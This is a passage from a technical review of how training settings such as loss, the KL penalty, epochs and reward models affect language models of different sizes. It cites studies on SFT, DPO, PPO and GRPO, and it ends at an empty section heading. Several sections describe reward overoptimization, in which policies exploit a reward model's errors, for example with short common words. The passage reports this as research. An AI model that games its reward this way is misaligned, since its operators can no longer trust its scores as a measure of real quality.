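Two models can have almost the same loss and still differ widely in a particular behavior. Suppose that 5% of the training answers open with a compliment to the user, and that one fine-tuned model opens with a compliment 2% of the time and another 10% of the time. At the point where the answer begins, both have an average loss about 0.016 nats above the minimum, because underestimating the frequency as 2% raises the loss about as much as overestimating it as 10%. Averaged over an answer of 100 tokens, the excess is less than 0.0002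 nats per token for either model. The SFT sweep defined a near-optimal learning rate using a tolerance of 0.01 nats, which is more than fifty times larger and therefore too coarse to detect this fivefold difference in how often the models compliment the user.

Loss is still useful for the purpose it served in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, because within a fixed combination of model, dataset and tuning method, lower loss went with better performance on the trained task, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. But models with similar loss can behave differently outside that task. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B with Muon, an optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole, whereas AdamW scales each weight's update separately. The best Muon and AdamW runs differed by at most 0.012 nats in loss and performed about equally well on the trained task, but the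 Muon models scored an average of 9 percentage points higher on IFEval, a test of general instruction-following.

Changing the learning rate schedule produced a larger gap. In a single test on Qwen3-8B, the learning rate stayed constant for eight epochs in one run and decayed in another. Validation loss was 0.13 with the constant rate and 0.14 with the decaying rate, but the constant-rate model followed only 15% of the IFEval prompts correctly, while the decaying-rate model followed 39%.

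## How one KL penalty acts at different model sizes

The KL penalty seems better suited than the learning rate to training models of different sizes equally, because it depends on changes in a model's answers rather than in its weights. If all sizes share a reward model and train to the optimum, the same $\beta$ shifts the log-odds between any two answers by the same amount at every size. The models can still end up at different distances from their starting behavior, because that distance also depends on how often each model gave each answer before training.

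### The best policy for a given β

For one prompt, the RLHF objective (expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence) has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Rewriting the objective in terms of $\pi^*$ shows why this policy is the best one:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

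The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for every policy. The last term is zero if $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so no other policy does as well. The optimum is therefore the reference policy with each answer reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. For two answers $a$ and $b$, $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} + \frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}$$

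Model size enters only through the reference policy. Suppose that a prompt has one good and one bad answer, the good one scores 1 higher, and $\beta = 0.5$. Training to the optimum then adds 2 to the log-odds of the good answer, which multiplies its odds by 7.39, whatever the size of the model. But the effect on behavior varies widely:

| Good answers before training | After training | Change (percentage points) | KL divergence (nats) |
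|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 5.9 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 45.1% | 35.1 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 88.1% | 38.1 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 8.5 | 0.06 |

The same $\beta$ can therefore change either the small model or the large model more. If the small model starts at 10% and the large one at 90%, the small model changes about four times as much. If they start at 1% and 10%, the large model changes about six times as much.

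Log-odds are a reasonable scale for measuring how much training changes a choice between two fixed answers, since percentage points mislead near 0% and 100%. But a behavior such as flattery covers many possible answers with different scores, and the shift in log-odds for the whole group depends on which of them the model tended to write before training. Suppose that plain answers score 0, a small model's flattering answers all score 1, and a large model's flattering answers score 1 half the time and 2 the other half. At $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of 7.4 in the small model and 31 in the large one, even though both use the same reward model.

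The spread of a model's rewards also affects how far training moves it. If the rewards of its initial answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ raises the average reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and moves $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ nats from the reference policy. Doubling the spread at the same $\beta$ therefore quadruples both.

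### Runs that stop before the optimum

All of this assumes that training reaches the optimum, but real runs often stop far short of it. With InstructGPT's $\beta = 0.02$, a reward gap of 1 adds 50 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about $5 \times 10^{21}$, so the optimal policy would produce almost nothing but its highest-scoring answers. A run of 500 batches is very unlikely to reach that optimum. The penalty also does little to restrain the policy during training. Raising the good answer's probability from 10% to 100% takes 2.3 nats of KL, which adds a penalty of only 0.046 units of reward at this $\beta$, while the expected reward rises by 0.9.

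When the penalty is this weak, the learning rate, the number of steps and the model's speed of learning largely determine where the run ends. Two models with the same $\beta$ may stop at different fractions of the way to their optima, so their log-odds need not shift by the same amount. Gao and colleagues found that even an active KL penalty behaved much like early stopping in their experiments.

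In DPO, $\beta$ also affects how fast the model learns, as Kruzhilov (2026) shows in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*. Let $\Delta$ be how much training has widened the log-probability gap between the better and worse answers. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to $\Delta$ has size $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which is $\beta/2$ at the start. Lowering $\beta$ weakens the pull toward the reference policy, but it also shrinks the updates.

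As a result, a lower $\beta$ does not always let the model move further. Kruzhilov trained a 4B Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent at one learning rate and several values of $\beta$, using five random seeds for each of the main settings. The KL divergence reached 0.54 nats per token at $\beta = 0.01$ and 0.83 at $\beta = 0.002$, but at the smallest values the model barely moved. Kruzhilov explains this by assuming that learning effectively stops once the gradient falls to some tolerance $\tau$, which stands for noise, the decay of the learning rate and the limited length of the run. The gap at which learning stops is then

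$$\Delta_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

for $\beta$ above $2\tau$. Below that value, the gradient is under the tolerance from the start. The gap is largest when $\beta$ is about $4.6\tau$. In these runs, $\tau$ was about 0.0006, which puts the peak near $\beta = 0.0028$.

Adam rescales gradients, which hides much of this effect, although Kruzhilov saw the same weakening with AdamW at very small $\beta$. The main experiment used one 4B model, so the consequence for model size is untested. But a model that learns faster gets further before the run ends, which amounts to a smaller $\tau$. The same $\beta$ could therefore be below the peak for one model size and above it for another, in which case lowering $\beta$ would move the first model less and the second more.

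The loss curves might not show such a difference, because the DPO loss depends only on the product $\beta\Delta$. Kruzhilov found runs at different $\beta$ whose loss curves were almost identical but whose KL divergences differed severalfold.

### Answer length

The KL divergence for an answer is the sum of the divergences at each of its tokens, averaged over the answers that the policy writes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

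PPO software usually applies the penalty in this form. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical version, which subtracts $\beta$ times the log-probability ratio at every token and adds the reward model's score only at the last token.

When the KL penalty is summed over tokens, a longer answer incurs a larger penalty for the same change per token. Suppose two models each move by 0.01 nats per token, but one writes 100 tokens per answer and the other 400. Their divergences are 1 and 4 nats, and at $\beta = 0.05$ the penalties are 0.05 and 0.2 units of reward. If larger models write longer answers before training, the same $\beta$ therefore restrains them more.

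Answer length also makes published KL figures hard to compare, because some papers report nats per token and others nats per answer. Kruzhilov's 0.83 nats per token would be 166 nats over a 200-token answer.

### The scale of the reward

Multiplying every reward and $\beta$ by the same number leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the strength of the penalty depends on the scale of the reward as well as on $\beta$. Policies that share a reward model share that scale, but if each size has its own reward model, the scale can change with size. Suppose a small reward model gives the better of two answers a 73% chance of winning and a large one gives it 88%, which correspond to score gaps of about 1 and 2. At $\beta = 0.5$, the smaller gap multiplies the odds of the better answer by 7.4 and the larger gap by 55, so the policy trained with the large reward model has a much weaker effective penalty.

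Suitable values of $\beta$ can differ tenfold. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which introduced a system for simulating human feedback with language models, researchers tuned $\beta$ and used 0.02 for PPO with human feedback and 0.002 with simulated feedback. They note that the right value depends on the scale of the rewards and on when training stops.

In Kruzhilov's derivation, the $\beta$ in DPO equals the KL coefficient divided by the amount of noise in the judges' preferences, so the same $\beta$ corresponds to a larger KL coefficient when the judges are less consistent.

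Ivison and colleagues compared 13B and 70B reward models, trained on the same preference data, while keeping the policy at 13B. The policy was Tülu 2, a post-trained version of Llama 2. In pilot runs they tried $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.025, 0.0325 and 0.05, and chose 0.05 for the 13B reward model and 0.0325 for the 70B one. Overall performance dropped sharply as $\beta$ fell with the 13B reward model. It was more stable with the 70B model, and the policy did better at a lower $\beta$.

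The researchers attribute this to accuracy, since a policy has more trouble finding errors to exploit in a better reward model. They did not test whether a difference in reward scale contributed. Their PPO runs worked well with reward models whose scores had very different ranges, even without normalizing the scores. This suggests that scale matters less in practice than the theory implies, but they judged the runs by final performance, and two policies can perform equally well after changing by different amounts. Their software also rescaled the combined reward and penalty within each batch, which keeps the size of the updates steady but does not change the ratio of reward to penalty.

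The best $\beta$ also depended on what the researchers measured. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares answers, was highest at the lowest $\beta$ shown, while accuracy on school mathematics fell. GPT-4 had also supplied the preferences for training the reward models, so moving further toward a high reward score helped on a test that GPT-4 judged.

Ivison and colleagues never changed the size of the policy, so they did not directly test whether larger policies need a different $\beta$. Their results still matter for studies that pair each policy with a reward model of its own size, because if the best $\beta$ falls as reward models grow, a shared $\beta$ will be too low for the small pairs, too high for the large ones, or both.

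### DPO and similar methods at three model sizes

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence on policy size in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 pairs of better and worse summaries. After SFT, they ran DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same pairs. They tested seven values of $\beta$ for each method and size. Every run lasted one epoch at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. GPT-4 then compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

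At the same $\beta$, the 1B model reached a much higher KL divergence than the larger models and won fewer comparisons. Its quality began to fall almost as soon as it moved away from its reference policy. The 6.9B model was less prone to this decline, and with IPO it stayed closer to its reference policy and its quality barely fell. Across the experiments, win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. In the 6.9B runs that moved furthest from the reference policy, quality often peaked after a quarter of the epoch.

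This is clear evidence that the same $\beta$ did not produce the same movement, but it does not isolate the effect of $\beta$, because the learning rate was also the same at every size. Under the width argument from pretraining, the larger models should have moved more, but they moved less. Perhaps the 1B model started further from the preferred summaries, or its summaries grew longer and accumulated more divergence. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

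The DPO loss allows such differences because it constrains only the answers in the data. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with one prompt, three possible answers and two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other the reverse. Suppose the reference policy gives the three answers probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%. A policy that keeps these probabilities has the lowest possible loss, but so does one that gives them 1%, 1% and 98%, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the first two probabilities. The second policy has a KL divergence of 2.2 nats from the reference, yet the two policies have the same loss at every value of $\beta$. Two models can therefore fit the same pairs equally well and drift by different amounts on answers outside those pairs.

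The models also differed in how closely their changes tracked answer length. For each model and checkpoint, Rafailov and colleagues had the trained policy answer new prompts, then measured how well an answer's length predicted the log-ratio between its probabilities under the trained and reference policies. Length explained much more of the variation at 1B than at 2.8B or 6.9B. It also explained more in runs with small KL budgets, so the 1B model's greater divergence is unlikely to explain the difference between sizes. The researchers suggest that models with limited capacity rely more on simple features of the data, such as length. Correcting for length in the training objective did not prevent overoptimization in the 2.8B model, so length was not the only problem.

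These are older models trained on a single task, and the result has had little direct follow-up. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied $\beta$ and policy size in a grid of RLHF runs with a reward model and reported how far each policy moved. Mahadik and colleagues varied both in a DPO grid, but the best overall $\beta$ on their main dataset was always the lowest tested, so their results cannot show whether the true optimum changes with model size.

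In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 policies from 0.6B to 8B parameters to write stories with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of answers and a judge model ranks them. They used $\beta = 0.02$ for every size. In a separate sweep, they lowered $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002, with 4B as the study's default policy size. This fiftyfold reduction raised the peak rating from 357 to 1,122 Elo and the KL divergence at the peak from about 0.06 to 0.89. The KL values are rough because the researchers had smoothed them, but a fifteenfold rise is still far below the 2,500-fold rise that the formula for normally distributed rewards would give at the optimum. This suggests that the length of the run did more than $\beta$ to limit how far these policies moved.

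### Fixing the KL divergence instead of β

If the same $\beta$ lets models move by different amounts, one remedy is to choose a KL target and let $\beta$ vary. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) describes such a rule for training Llama 3.2 models. The software multiplies $\beta$ by 1.5 if the measured divergence is more than 20% above the target of 0.03, divides it by 1.5 if the divergence is more than 20% below, and always keeps $\beta$ between 0.02 and 0.15. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) used an adaptive $\beta$ with a target of 6 nats for each of five models from 70M to 410M parameters.

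A rule like this can slow a model that moves too fast, but it can do little for one that moves too slowly. Lowering $\beta$ only weakens the penalty, and the model still needs a useful reward signal and enough steps to reach the target. In *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, $\beta$ cannot fall below 0.02 even if the policy has barely moved. Researchers who rely on a target therefore need to check the divergence each model reached. Adaptive penalties have become less common. Ivison and colleagues noted in 2024 that most recent PPO implementations used a fixed $\beta$, as their own did.

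Even if the rule works perfectly and every model reaches the same KL divergence, their behavior can change by different amounts. In the two-answer example, 0.41 nats is enough to take a model from 1% good answers to 19%, from 10% to 45%, or from 50% to 92%. A model that starts at 90% needs only 0.11 nats to reach 100%. If it still reaches the 0.41-nat target, the other 0.3 nats must come from other changes, such as different wording among its good answers.

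Rewards have the same problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that if rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy that moves at most $K$ nats can raise the average reward by no more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

If two models' initial answers have reward spreads of 1 and 0.5, their optimal policies at $\beta = 0.5$ gain 2 and 0.5 units of reward and move 2 and 0.5 nats from the initial policies. If both instead move 2 nats, they can gain at most 2 and 1 units. In this example, matching the divergence instead of $\beta$ narrows the gap in reward from fourfold to twofold but does not close it.

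The formula also gives only an upper limit. A policy can use nats on changes that don't raise the reward, and the results on length suggest that models of different sizes may use them differently. Aouad and colleagues derived a second limit, set by the number of comparisons in the preference data, beyond which a larger KL budget cannot guarantee any further gain in true reward. Their experiments varied the size of the reward model but drew all answers from the same 4B model, so they do not test how the limits change with policy size.

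Some evidence suggests that equal divergence can have very different results in practice. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained the same three Pythia sizes on the same summarization task with reinforcement learning. In one set of runs, they replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for giving less probable answers. The divergence grew steadily at 1B and 6.9B without an immediate collapse in quality. At 2.8B, similar divergence came with severe overoptimization. They conclude that the divergence a model can tolerate depends on the model.

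This result is weaker evidence about runs with an ordinary KL penalty, which remained stable at all three sizes when well tuned. Each setting also had only one run, but the 2.8B model failed at all six bonus sizes tested, so a single unlucky run is not enough to explain the failures. The results also don't follow a simple size trend, because the 6.9B model behaved more like the 1B model than the 2.8B one. At equal divergence, comparing only the 1B and 2.8B models could suggest that larger models are more prone to overoptimization, while comparing only the 2.8B and 6.9B models could suggest the opposite.

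## How the same data and number of epochs act at different model sizes

Models trained on the same data for the same number of epochs go through each example equally often, but they may not learn the same amount from it. In reinforcement learning the differences can be extreme, because a model gets no reward signal from problems it always or never solves. In SFT, every example gives some signal, and the evidence that model size has a large effect is much weaker.

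### Examples written by one model

SFT pushes up the score of each token in an example answer in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. A token at 90% gets a push of 0.1, and one at 30% gets 0.7. Adam rescales gradients, so smaller pushes overall do not necessarily mean smaller steps. But the tokens the model gave low probability contribute most to each update, and a model that already predicts most of an answer has little left to learn from it.

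Developers often use one model to write the examples for every size. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 1.5B, 3B and 7B on 1,198 successful attempts by a large DeepSeek model to plan trips with search tools. These attempts were probably closer to the 7B model's own output than to the 1.5B model's. They trained the 1.5B model for six epochs and the others for four, to compensate for the smallest model's less certain initial predictions. The 1.5B model still completed only 6.9% of test tasks, compared with 12.2% for the 3B model and 19.7% for the 7B model. Wu and colleagues did not report how probable the examples were under each model, so the results don't show whether the larger models did better because the examples were closer to their own output or because they were more capable in general.

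In DPO, each policy starts out identical to its reference policy, so the initial loss is the same at every model size, however improbable the two answers in a preference pair are. But when a policy would almost never write either answer, changing their relative probability affects its behavior only if the change carries over to answers it does write. This carry-over could depend on model size, but the experiments described here do not measure it.

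### Problems that are too easy or too hard

Much recent reinforcement learning uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at each problem and compares their rewards. Attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

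Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. For a policy that solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of this in a group of eight independent attempts is

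$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

| Chance of solving each problem | Groups without a signal | Useful groups per 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 992 |
| 25% or 75% | 10% | 900 |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 570 |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 337 |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 77 |

If a small model solves each problem 5% of the time, a medium one 50% and a large one 95%, the medium model gets about three times as many useful groups from the same epoch as either of the others. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every mixed group a similar weight, since the squared advantages of its eight attempts always add up to 8. But a group whose attempts all get the same reward still provides no signal, so the difference between the models remains.

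As both models improve, more of the small model's groups contain both correct and incorrect attempts, while the large model has fewer problems left that it fails. Larger groups reduce this imbalance but require more computation. At a success rate of 5% or 95%, increasing the attempts per problem from 8 to 32 reduces the share of groups without a training signal from 66% to 19%.

### Mathematical reinforcement learning from 0.5B to 72B

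Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used one GRPO recipe for seven Qwen2.5 sizes from 0.5B to 72B. They trained on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a batch size of 512 and a KL coefficient of 0.001 at every size, and ran each configuration three times. Their main measure was the error rate $L$ on 500 held-out problems, which they fitted with

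$$\log L = -k(N)\log D + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

Here $N$ is the model size, $D$ the amount of training data, and $E(N)$ a constant for each size. The exponent $k(N)$ measures how quickly the error rate falls as the data grows. It rises with model size toward the limit $K_{\max}$ and reaches half of that limit at size $N_0$.

One fit for the pretrained models gave $K_{\max} = 0.135$ and $N_0 = 11.5$ billion parameters. With these values, doubling the data lowers the error rate by 0.4% of its current value at 0.5B, 3.5% at 7B, 6.7% at 32B and 7.8% at 72B. Most of the gain in learning efficiency therefore comes before 32B. With equal compute, the 32B model led the 72B model early in training because it completed more steps. The same form of law fitted Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B, with a smaller $K_{\max}$ of about 0.09.

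This is strong evidence that equal data reduced error by unequal amounts, but which model appears to have changed more can depend on the measure. Lowering the error rate from 98% to 93% is a relative reduction of only 5%, yet it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 3.7. Lowering it from 50% to 40% is a larger relative reduction, 20%, but multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The choice of measure matters here because the trained 0.5B model solved only 7% of the held-out problems, while the 72B model solved 61%.

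The choice of problems may also have contributed. Tan and colleagues ordered them from easy to hard by how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved them. Problems of medium difficulty for that model are probably very hard for a 0.5B model, which would get no signal from most of its groups. The low exponent at 0.5B may therefore reflect a shortage of useful problems as well as slower learning from each one. The shared learning rate may also have affected the results, especially the leveling-off at the largest sizes, because a rate that suits 7B may not suit 72B.

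### Tool-using agents under four rewards

After SFT, Wu and colleagues trained their three travel-planning models with GRPO for five epochs on 1,000 tasks, using groups of eight. Each plan had to follow commonsense rules, such as not inventing hotels, and the user's own requirements, such as a budget. They compared four rewards:

- **Partial credit** added points for the share of rules followed, for completing each of the two sets of rules, and for full success.
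- **Set credit** gave points only for complete sets of rules and for full success.
- **Success only** gave a point for a plan that followed every rule.
- **Staged** used partial credit for two epochs, set credit for two, and success only for the last.

The table gives the share of 1,000 test tasks that each model completed successfully:

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
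| Partial credit | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Set credit | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Staged | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit from staged rewards and larger ones from partial credit throughout. The evidence is stronger for the 7B model, where partial credit beat the staged reward by 5.8 points. At 1.5B, the staged reward scored only 1.1 points higher on success, less than the sampling error of about 1.5 points in each result. The study also doesn't report how much results varied across repeated runs.

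With partial credit, training raised the success rate more in the larger models, by 26 percentage points at 1.5B, 35 at 3B and 43 at 7B, but it raised the odds of success by nearly the same factor at every size, between 6.4 and 6.9. With the staged reward, the odds rose 7.2-fold in the two smaller models and 5.4-fold at 7B.

At 1.5B, the success-only reward worked about as well as the others, although the group-of-eight formula suggests it should have been much less useful at that size. If every task had been equally hard, all eight attempts would initially have failed, giving no training signal, in 56% of groups at 1.5B, 35% at 3B and 17% at 7B. The true shares were probably higher, because varied difficulty produces more such groups at the same average success rate. The reward may still have worked because a few early successes raised the success rate enough for most later groups to give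 a signal.

Training only on hard tasks slowed learning in a separate test of a 3B model. With the staged reward and the same number of updates, the model reached 49.9% success when trained on a mixture of easy, medium and hard tasks, but only 25.9% when trained on hard tasks alone. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to how rarely attempts at the hard tasks succeeded. They ran this test only at 3B, so it is unclear whether a 7B model would have learned more from the hard tasks.

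The better algorithm also depended on model size. The researchers compared GRPO with DAPO, a variant that discards groups in which every attempt earns the same reward. DAPO raised success from 30.1% to 36.9% at 1.5B but lowered it from 48.2% to 45.6% at 3B and from 62.8% to 58.4% at 7B. The researchers did not replace the discarded groups, so DAPO gave the 1.5B model no extra informative tasks, although discarding groups can increase the weight of those that remain. The comparison used set credit for the 1.5B and 3B models and partial credit for the 7B model.

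### More examples in supervised fine-tuning

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that model size had almost no effect on how much SFT gained from new data. It trained Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B with LoRA for one epoch on 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 examples from two business datasets. At all three sizes, tripling the number of examples lowered validation loss by about 20% on one dataset and 8% on the other.

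The narrow range of sizes does not fully explain the contrast with mathematical reinforcement learning. Over the same range, the fit by Tan and colleagues predicts that tripling the data lowers the error rate by 3.8% at 4B and 7.8% at 14B. The contrast may come partly from the measures, since one study used loss on example answers and the other used the share of wrong solutions. The training signal may also matter, because in SFT a model learns from every example answer, even one it could never have produced, while reinforcement learning gets no signal from a group in which every attempt fails.

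This is good evidence that model size doesn't greatly affect how much a model gains from more SFT data, at least between 4B and 14B parameters. It does not cover very small models.

### Repeated passes

The same researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 examples for one, two, four or eight epochs, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Validation loss was lowest at about two epochs in every case. By eight epochs, it was 40% to 120% above its minimum on the harder tasks. Scores from a judge model held steady or rose, though, so the models did not get worse at the trained task.

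General instruction-following declined with more epochs in about half the cases. In the steepest decline, Qwen3-8B followed 78% of IFEval prompts correctly before tuning, 73% after two epochs, and 34% after eight. A study that measures only the trained task could therefore miss most of the effect of additional epochs.

Even with 10,000 or 15,000 examples, training for four epochs gave a higher loss than the better of one or two epochs in all 12 comparisons. Replacing repeated passes over 5,000 examples with the same total number of passes over 10,000 examples lowered the loss by an average of 16%.

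The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B, and its validation loss rose faster after its minimum than that of the 8B models. They suggest that a smaller model exhausts the data sooner. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (Ruan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite for Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B trained on mathematics with LoRA. The larger models had lower test perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) early in training, but their perplexity then rose faster. The two studies used different models, sizes and tasks, so neither result looks like a general rule.

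Loss can rise while accuracy holds because each pass of SFT makes the example solution more probable and the alternatives less probable, including other valid solutions. The model becomes overconfident in one method of reaching the answer, but that method still works. When Ruan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 75.6% after three epochs and 76.4% after ten. Over the same period, its test perplexity rose about 4.5-fold, its answers became less varied, and its average accuracy on less familiar tests fell from 60.2% to 58.1%.

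Reinforcement learning appears to tolerate more repetition, perhaps because the model generates new attempts on every pass. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed and replaced new problems with repeated ones. Repeating problems up to 25 times did not significantly raise the error rate, but 100 repetitions caused overfitting. In the travel-planning study, the 3B model reached 49.9% success after five passes over 1,000 tasks but only 37.5% after about 50 passes over 100 tasks. Neither study reports how the tolerable number of passes changes with model size.

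### Memorization

Tests of exact recall give the clearest evidence that the same number of passes over the same data can affect models of different sizes differently. *Democratizing AI* (2025) continued the pretraining of Llama-type models from 1B to 405B on Wikipedia articles, with the same learning rate schedule and batch size throughout. Each model trained on one set of 200 articles once, another set four times and a third set six times. An article counted as memorized if the model could reproduce its last 50 tokens exactly.

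After six passes over the articles, models from 1B to 13B had memorized less than 1% of them on average, while the 70B versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 had memorized 47% and 67%. The 70B models memorized about 5% after a single pass. The 405B model memorized more slowly than the 70B models, which the researchers attribute to using the same hyperparameters for every size. They ran the 405B experiment only once, but if their explanation is right, the shared hyperparameters reversed the trend of larger models memorizing faster for the largest model.

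Recall probably improves less abruptly between 13B and 70B than the jump suggests, because the test requires 50 correct tokens in a row. If errors on each token are independent, raising per-token accuracy from 90% to 99% raises the pass rate from 0.5% to 61%.

Other measures also rise with size, though more gradually:

- *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) followed Pythia models over eight epochs of fine-tuning and found more partial memorization in the larger ones.
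- *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well an attacker could tell whether a text had been in the training data. Larger models gave away more when fine-tuning changed their weights, but size made little difference when it trained only an added prompt.
- *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) compared exact and paraphrased recall. Its fitted trends imply that a tenfold larger model scores 1.9 times as high on exact reproduction but only 1.3 times as high on paraphrased questions.

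The last result suggests that larger models gain more in repeating the wording of the training data than in recalling the knowledge it expresses. In a study of behavior, the number of epochs could therefore have more effect on how often a large model copies stock phrases than on its general tendencies.

*Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) proposes that larger models need fewer passes, or longer gaps between them, because they forget each example more slowly. The paper does not test this hypothesis.

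### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can also erase older abilities, and studies disagree about whether larger models lose more. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found much less forgetting in Qwen2.5-7B than in the 0.5B version when the researchers fine-tuned them on some language pairs and tested them on others. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found more forgetting in larger models. *CapTrack* (2026), which tested many abilities after several kinds of post-training, found no consistent trend, although smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources.

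The disagreement may partly come from how developers pretrained the models. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models trained on fewer tokens are easier to fine-tune. Developers often pretrain every model in a family on a similar amount of text, so the smaller models get more tokens per parameter. Comparing sizes within such a family therefore also compares different numbers of tokens per parameter.

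Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, largely avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, from 41M to 1.27B, on roughly 100 tokens per parameter. They then fine-tuned each model on text from one of 12 domains and measured how much its loss on pretraining text rose. Without any pretraining text in the mix, they modeled the rise as

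$$A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{N^{\alpha}} + E$$

where $D$ is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, $N$ the model size, and the other symbols are constants for each domain. For English Wikipedia, $\alpha$ was 0.53, so apart from the small constant $E$, a tenfold larger model forgot about 3.4 times less. Adding just 1% pretraining text to the fine-tuning data prevented most forgetting at little or no cost to the new task.

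Some of the apparent benefit of size may come from the larger models' lower learning rates. Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned each model at one-thirtieth of its peak pretraining rate, so the fine-tuning rate was about $3.3 \times 10^{-5}$ for the three smaller models and $10^{-5}$ for the two larger ones. Lower rates can reduce forgetting, as *Forgetting in Language Models* also found.

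## How one reward model acts on policies of different sizes

A reward model gives an answer the same score whichever policy wrote it. But policies of different sizes write different answers, so training with the same reward model can improve one policy a lot and another very little. OpenAI used a single 6B reward model for all three sizes of InstructGPT, while other researchers have matched the size of the reward model to the policy. In two experiments with a shared reward model, larger policies gained less than smaller ones, though it is unclear how much of the difference came from the reward model. Matching the sizes creates another problem, because small reward models are easier to exploit.

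### What makes a reward model strong or weak for a policy

How strong a reward model is relative to a policy depends on at least four things: how much the policy can still improve, how much the reward model's scores vary across the policy's answers, whether the reward model was trained on similar answers, and how easily the policy can exploit the reward model's errors.

Suppose a reward model scores essays by the share of words that it judges correctly spelled. A policy that misspells 20% of its words can gain up to 0.2, while one that misspells 1% can gain only 0.01. But the first policy cannot learn from its essays if every one has exactly 20% errors, because they all score the same, just as a model cannot learn from problems it never solves. It can learn if its essays range from 10% to 30% errors, even if their average score is the same.

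The scores also need to be reliable for the kind of essay this policy writes. If the reward model was trained on fluent essays, its scores for the broken sentences of a very small policy may be close to arbitrary. A policy can also raise its score without writing better essays, for example by using only short, common words. Training remains useful for longer when such tricks are harder to find.

Larger policies usually have less room to improve, but the reward model will score their answers more reliably if the researchers collected its training comparisons from a large model.

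### Low reward variance slows learning

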